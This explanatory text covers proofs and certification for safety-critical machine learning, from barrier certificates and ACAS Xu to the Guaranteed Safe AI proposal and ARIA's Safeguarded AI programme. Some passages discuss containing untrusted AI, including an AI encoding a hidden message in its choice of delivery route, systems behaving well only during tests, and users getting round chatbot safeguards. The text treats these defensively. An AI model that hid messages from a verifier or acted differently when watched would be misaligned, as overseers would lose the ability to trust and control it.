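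A barrier function is at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and its value never crosses 0 as the system moves. The condition that it is at most 0 is therefore an invariant. A Lyapunov function shows that the system settles in the state it should reach. The function is 0 at that state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing on the way there, much like Floyd's decreasing quantity.

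Finding such a function is hard, but checking one is easier. Take the car under full braking, and let the candidate be

B = v² / k − gap,

where k is a number that training has to choose. Braking lowers v by 5 every second, so v² / k falls at a rate of 10v / k. The gap shrinks at a rate of v, which raises B by the same amount. B therefore changes at a rate of v − 10v / k, which is never positive if k is at most 10. With k = 10, B is at most 0 exactly when the car has room to stop. With k = 8 the certificate is valid but cautious, because it demands 50 metres at 20 metres per second when 40 are enough. If training proposes k = 12, a verifier can reject it with a counterexample, such as a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 34 metres. There B is below 0, but the car can't stop in time.

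In practice, the certificate is usually a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers in place of k. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a controller and a neural-network Lyapunov function together and had a solver search for states that violated the conditions. They added these states to the training data and retrained until the solver found none outside a small area around the target.

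As with machine-written proofs, the part that proposes the certificate doesn't have to be trustworthy if the check is sound. Training can't weaken the requirement, because people fix the unsafe states in advance. Verification is easier than for images, since the state of a simple machine consists of a few numbers. But the check relies on equations of motion, so the certificate is valid only for a machine that moves as they describe. The proof also has to be repeated if the controller changes, which isn't necessary when a monitor guards the controller.

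### Collisions in a system whose networks had passed

Each check that Katz and colleagues made on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017 covered the advice given at a single moment, but a collision depends on a series of moments. The network and the aircraft form a closed loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, and the new positions of the two aircraft become the network's next inputs.

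Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed this loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the possible positions, directions and speeds into small cells. Starting from the cells in which the two aircraft are dangerously close, they worked backwards, computing which cells the aircraft could have come from by following the network's advice, then the cells before those, and so on. If no such chain of cells had led back to the start of an encounter, the system would have been safe.

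Bak and Tran simplified the network's part of the calculation by rounding its inputs to one value per cell. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them without a network verifier. But a collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original, so when they found a dangerous history, they replayed the encounter with the original network. If the aircraft avoided each other, Bak and Tran used smaller cells and tried again.

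Eventually they found encounters in which the original system also led to a collision. They had made the analysis as favourable to the system as they could by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice immediately and turned ideally, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. The collisions therefore can't be blamed on bad measurements or unpredictable movements by the other aircraft.

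The 2017 proofs are still correct, because none of them concerned a sequence of turns. The new result applies to the networks of an early prototype, and we can't infer from a few bad encounters how often such encounters would happen. But the result is strong evidence that verifying a network's individual answers is no substitute for verifying what the system does with them.

### From requirements to lines of code

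Aviation regulators had demanding requirements for software long before neural networks. Under DO-178C, the standard that airliner software normally has to meet, the required work depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, while Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements to find code that no requirement calls for.

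DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets developers use formal methods instead of reviews or tests for some of these objectives. They must justify that the method is sound and state every assumption behind the analysis. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small pieces of code with proofs on the A380. Developers who use proofs must still run tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about code doesn't show that the code and the hardware work together.

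Neural networks fit badly into this system, partly because no one can trace a requirement to a particular weight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that coverage, the usual measure of how thorough tests are, also stops working. An instruction such as "if the gap is below 42.8, brake" has two outcomes, so exercising both takes at least two tests. Every unit of a network takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

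The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with what it calls learning assurance, which in effect accepts adaptive tuning and regulates how people do it. Developers must show that they found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the trained part meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and copes with new inputs. They must document where the data came from and check that it represents the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. They must also test on separate data and show that the network doesn't perform worse once it is moved from the training computers to the aircraft. EASA and the company Daedalean drew this process as a W in 2020, with a second V for data and training inside the V that engineers traditionally use for design and testing.

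Part of this has not been achieved yet. One objective is to provide a measurable limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data, and EASA has funded research into how to do this. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that some of the agency's objectives can only be verified by experiment and that others can't be verified at all.

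According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will therefore start by refusing learned parts at Levels A and B and accepting only networks trained in advance on labelled examples. It also gives no credit for placing a learned part inside a larger system. With conventional equipment, designers can sometimes assign a part a lower level because an independent part guards against its failure, which is the economic attraction of runtime assurance. EASA is still exploring methods for learned parts, including runtime monitors and formal analysis of networks. American engineers have had a standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, since 2017.

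### Frozen networks first

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed when they go into service, from "learning" systems, whose weights keep changing. Its first approvals are for learned systems only. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained network's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, although EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic in *WG-114*, its page on the working group for AI. Engineers can test a network with fixed weights and expect it to behave the same way later, whereas a learning system may have changed since it was tested.

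Runtime assurance could make this distinction less important. The braking proof does not depend on the weights of the learned controller, so it stays valid even if they change during every journey. If the network that measures the gap also keeps changing, the proof holds only if someone can show that the network's error stays within the limit. Delgrange suggests that agents keep checking their model of the world against new data, and change their behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every model that fits the data so far. Such methods have worked on small problems but do not yet scale to general ones.

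The FAA has started with a low-risk application. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The network is at Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, including a description of the training data, the conditions in which the network may operate, and test results. The older algorithm presumably made this easier, since engineers could compare the network's answers with those of the algorithm, a reference that a network for recognising runways lacks.

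A common standard is taking longer. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They invited comments on a draft in August 2025, when SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. In late 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE had moved the target to 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. EASA has meanwhile proposed extending its own guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation. Until those rules are final, manufacturers have to agree with the regulator case by case on how much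 evidence is enough.

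## Could an advanced AI system be given a proof of safety?

The proofs described so far mostly concern programs and machines with a narrow job. Some researchers want the same kind of guarantee for AI systems that can do most intellectual work better than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan. Seventeen people wrote it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex.

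They argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in such a system. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the situation to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and with better theory the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. (Bridge engineers managed this with models and safety margins, not machine-checked proofs, so the comparison supports their call for better models more than their call for proof.)

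### A model, a rule and a certificate

Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The plan requires three components:

- A world model describes how the grid, the weather and the customers respond to each command. It is an environment model on a larger scale.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the chance of a blackout in any year stays below 1 in 1,000.
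- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

A robustness proof relates a network's inputs to its outputs. A safety proof for an advanced AI system must also relate those outputs to their effects in the world, so the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, the model should include more possibilities than can really happen. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to choose the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation.

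They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely. A limit of 1 in 1,000 meets this condition, but "make the grid as reliable as possible" does not, because a powerful system could always do more to pursue it.

### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The numbers are comparable only within a column:

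| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models people have written | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A standard set of tests |
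| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties | Randomised tests of a property |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the rule must hold in every possible world | Rules built from parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
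| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 together |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Level 5 for world models works when the world makes no difference. A sorting program should return its input in order wherever it runs.

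Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Even level 8 may provide very little assurance for a neural network, because tests can reach only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Knowing exactly how many inputs remain untested doesn't help unless some further argument covers them. Level 10 is less important than it seems, because anyone with a formal proof needs to trust only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

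The eight example applications vary just as much. One translates a program from C to Rust and proves that both versions do the same thing. Its world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is a "climate agent" that designs ways to stabilise the climate. Its specification is to ensure the stability of the climate and the health of the ecosystem, which nobody has turned into a formula.

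Tegmark and Omohundro made a stronger claim in 2023, calling provably safe systems "the only path" to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task. They argue that a proof holds however clever the adversary is, because no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. They want proofs for hardware too, with each sensor, memory chip and processor carrying a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Larger systems would combine these parts. They would also replace neural networks with conventional, verified programs, either written directly by AI or extracted by automated tools from what a network has learned.

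The argument about adversaries is correct within the model, and the HACMS vehicles show that it can matter in practice. But an adversary can also attack whatever the model leaves out. To justify "the only path", Tegmark and Omohundro would separately have to show that no mixture of tests, monitoring and partial proofs could ever be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues also call their approach necessary, but they define it far more loosely, and an estimate that becomes accurate only with unlimited computation can qualify.

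### What exactly would someone prove?

Many of the disagreements become clearer once one asks what the proof is about. For the power grid, there are three candidates:

| Object of the proof | Example | What the proof must deal with |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | It never gives a dangerous command, whatever the grid's sensors report | All the weights, all the inputs and the grid |
| One plan that the network produces | Tomorrow's schedule keeps every power line within its limits | The schedule and the grid |
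| A conventional program that the network writes | The control program never sends a command above a set limit | The program and the computer it runs on |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that guaranteed safe AI allows the network to remain uninterpretable, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification.

### Billions of weights

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification. But he begins his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* by arguing that nobody can usefully reason about the few billion weights of even a small language model. He adds that proofs which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers will be irrelevant to the running model.

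Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen, largely agrees with the critics on this point. In her reply to them, she says the proposal doesn't seek guarantees about large AI models themselves, although a world model might contain some small networks. This excludes the most direct meaning of "proving an AI safe", and the evidence on network verification suggests she is right to exclude it. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, and the properties proved about it covered small changes to particular images.

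Other researchers still hope to prove properties of a network by first working out how it computes its answers. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and their colleagues tried this on a very small transformer with one layer and one attention head. In the main experiments, the network receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all and prove the network's exact accuracy, which is above 99%. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs.

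A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works. Roughly, the attention head gives most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. The researchers turned this into a proof by bounding how much attention the smaller numbers could attract and how far they could then distort the output. This proof checked combinations of three numbers instead of four, about 64³ = 262,144 cases, and still guaranteed an accuracy above 90%. Proofs that did not check these combinations were even shorter but guaranteed much less, and the shortest certified less than half of the inputs.

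The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained copies of the network. They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful explanation gave a better bound. Proof length could therefore serve as a test of whether someone understands a network.

The main obstacle was the many small deviations from the explanation. Suppose 64 of them can each shift a result by up to 0.1 in either direction. They probably mostly cancel, and if their signs were random and independent, a typical total would be about 0.8. But nobody has proved that they cancel, so the proof has to allow for the worst case, 6.4. Each further layer adds more deviations.

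### Arguments that assume independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, wants to keep the explanation but stop requiring proof. In 2022 its researchers Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. For the 64 deviations, such an argument would estimate a total of around 0.8.

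Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar calculation for redundant sensors. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues require someone to show that the failures are independent before using this figure. In a heuristic argument, the estimate starts at one in a million and changes when someone notices, for example, that fog blinds both sensors. New information may therefore force someone to withdraw a heuristic argument, but not a proof whose assumptions stay the same. Until that information arrives, the heuristic estimate could be much too low.

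ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate the chance that a model does something catastrophic on an input too rare to appear in tests. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. One method searched for the inputs most likely to cause the output, sampled those more often and corrected the estimate for the oversampling. Another recorded the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it, which is closer to what ARC wants. Both did better than plain sampling, but the first did best.

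In January 2026, ARC published a collection of trained networks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as a challenge to explain them completely. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC's researchers had explained the very smallest networks but only partly understood this one. The researchers may find methods that also work on larger networks, but neither compact proofs nor heuristic arguments are close to covering a model with billions of parameters.

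### Is this DNA sequence harmless?

Checking one plan at a time avoids having to prove anything about the AI's weights, but it still requires the world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to convince him that the model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

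Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This does make the beliefs easier to audit, but Smith's example of the moon over Greenland shows that everyone who reads a model can miss an assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. Even if they are right, the accurate model may be another network that nobody can inspect. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable.

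They suggest including the model's unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this gives 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. For 99% over 1,000 steps, ε has to be about 1 in 100,000. The verifier can't supply ε, so people have to estimate it by comparing the model with what happens, and the guarantee again rests partly on experiments. One remedy is to approve a system only for a short period, then shut it down unless the verifier approves it again.

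Andrew Dickson has made the most detailed case that adequate models don't exist for the dangers people worry about most. His main example is a machine that makes DNA to order, with a proof that each sequence is harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

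Ammann replies that a guarantee doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to model each pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair could let the virus into a cell. Each model would cover a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a safety rule but a drawback for medicine.

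This is a good answer to the demand for a whole-body simulation, but it narrows the claim, because a sequence can do harm in other ways. Dickson mentions DNA inserted directly into human cells, and a toxin doesn't have to enter through a virus. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a much easier version, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain" means a fixed list, engineers could already try to prove that the software refuses every sequence that matches an entry. The proof would not cover pathogens missing from the list, and a more capable AI would increase the danger from those.

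### Incomplete data and unpredictable people

Even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of the system it describes. Dickson notes that Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

Ammann replies that a model can give limits for a quantity instead of an exact value. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a safety proof must then hold for every temperature in that range. The proof for the car in the crosswind treated the wind and the sensor error this way. The method works when physics or measurement provides a limit that is true and tight enough to be useful.

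It's unclear what the limit would be for people. Another researcher asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overestimate of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. If the model includes every possible human response to a message, the verifier will reject almost every message. Dickson adds that a developer can't know whether someone who receives a chatbot's answer will post it, use it in a speech or ignore it, and that a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context.

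Ammann concedes most of this. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids and supply chains. It is meant for AI systems that are dangerous enough to need containment but unable to discover new physics that the world model lacks. To deal with manipulation by these systems, she would prevent them from talking to people freely and let people receive only outputs that the verifier has approved.

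An untrusted AI could still hide something in its choice between acceptable plans. If a van can make 20 deliveries in any order, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, enough to encode a secret 61-bit message. Ammann proposes proving that the answer is unique as well as correct. The specification could ask for the shortest route and, if several tie, the one that comes first alphabetically. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, the verifier could limit how much choice the AI has. The researcher who asked about psychology also wanted to know what fraction of valuable work has answers that people can verify in this way, but nobody has given a figure.

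Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters argue the approach is feasible by describing well-understood, closed domains, but argue it is important by describing dangerous general-purpose AI. Ammann's concessions partly support his complaint. Her best reply is that many narrow applications could together provide significant protection, especially if they secure infrastructure that a hostile AI would attack.

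### Which machine does the certificate describe?

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer may be able to check a proof about a DNA synthesiser but not know whether the machine they receive matches the design in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden circuits. A chatbot user can't even see the computer it runs on. Dickson concludes that certificates would need continual physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to allow.

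Someone who did not do the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns this system and not another one. Ammann's research plan *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, still lists this problem as open. The proposed solution is to bind the certificate to the system cryptographically and to use hardware that reveals tampering. FlashProve, a protocol for showing which language model produced a reply, handles part of this, but people also need a way to establish that the hardware is trustworthy.

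The objection is much weaker against ordinary software. A user can compile a proved program from its source or compare the file with the one in the proof, and anyone can run the proof checker. The model of the world is also small, describing the programming language or the processor and perhaps the operating system, all of which people designed.

Both critics support this use of proof. Dickson thinks verified code will be valuable in power plants and water treatment, but he points out that it leaves many risks unaddressed. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If proof eliminated all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall from about 50% to 40%.

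Hatfield-Dodds denies that verified software could replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI. He expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks, so people will keep using it for them. He also thinks people can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot. A proof that the robot's software has no bugs would not show that the action was good. Ammann does not claim otherwise. She argues that secure software would leave a hostile person or AI system with fewer ways to do damage, whatever their goals.

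Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time with the hard part, modeling biology and society, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He accepted that AI could find proofs, and the machine-written proofs of 2025 and 2026 have confirmed that. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also propose specifications and find cases where two of them give different results. That help is already useful for software, but no comparable result exists for a model of a human body or an economy.

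### Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple tried out the plan as director of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) set the goal of demonstrating, in at least one narrow domain, that AI could improve both the performance and the robustness of existing operations. A "gatekeeper" built from the three components would check what the AI proposed. According to Ammann, the programme was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

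Nine teams began to prepare applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team that wanted to use reinforcement learning to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators had not adopted reinforcement learning for this because it lacked safety guarantees, so the team planned to begin with specifications and a series of test problems. Another team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work.

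In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

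ARIA later dropped the planned second round of physical applications too, though it let the existing projects finish. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service, on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA dropped the second round because it considers that hypothesis false. A gatekeeper protects a power grid from its own AI controller, but it can't stop someone elsewhere from using a similar model without a gatekeeper.

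Dalrymple has become less hopeful about proof for AI systems in general. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as saying that the science needed to make advanced systems reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thinks controlling and limiting the damage is the next best option. He has since become an adviser to the programme, and Ammann has taken over as director.

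In her plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and makes society's resilience the main aim. The £18 million has gone to an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to build formal models and proofs. Theorists on the project are looking for one mathematical language that can combine differential equations, random events, software and neural networks, so that engineers don't need a separate formalism for each part of a system. Other teams are working on ways for people to review the specifications, since everyone will have to trust these once machines write the proofs. Ammann acknowledges that how much agents can help still depends on how reliable and well-behaved they are.

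Cybersecurity is the first application. ARIA is funding eight projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. On the funding page of *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invites more teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the next batch of proposals.

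Tegmark's foundation has also focused on conventional software. The examples he presented in April 2026 included a key-value store, a storage component from Microsoft and lean-zip.

By late 2026, ARIA's pages described funded projects but no finished demonstration of an AI system running a physical operation under a proved guarantee. This leaves Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's request for a working example unmet, but it doesn't refute the original proposal, since ARIA stopped the physical work before the main test. The programme is due to end in 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will call for applications again before then.
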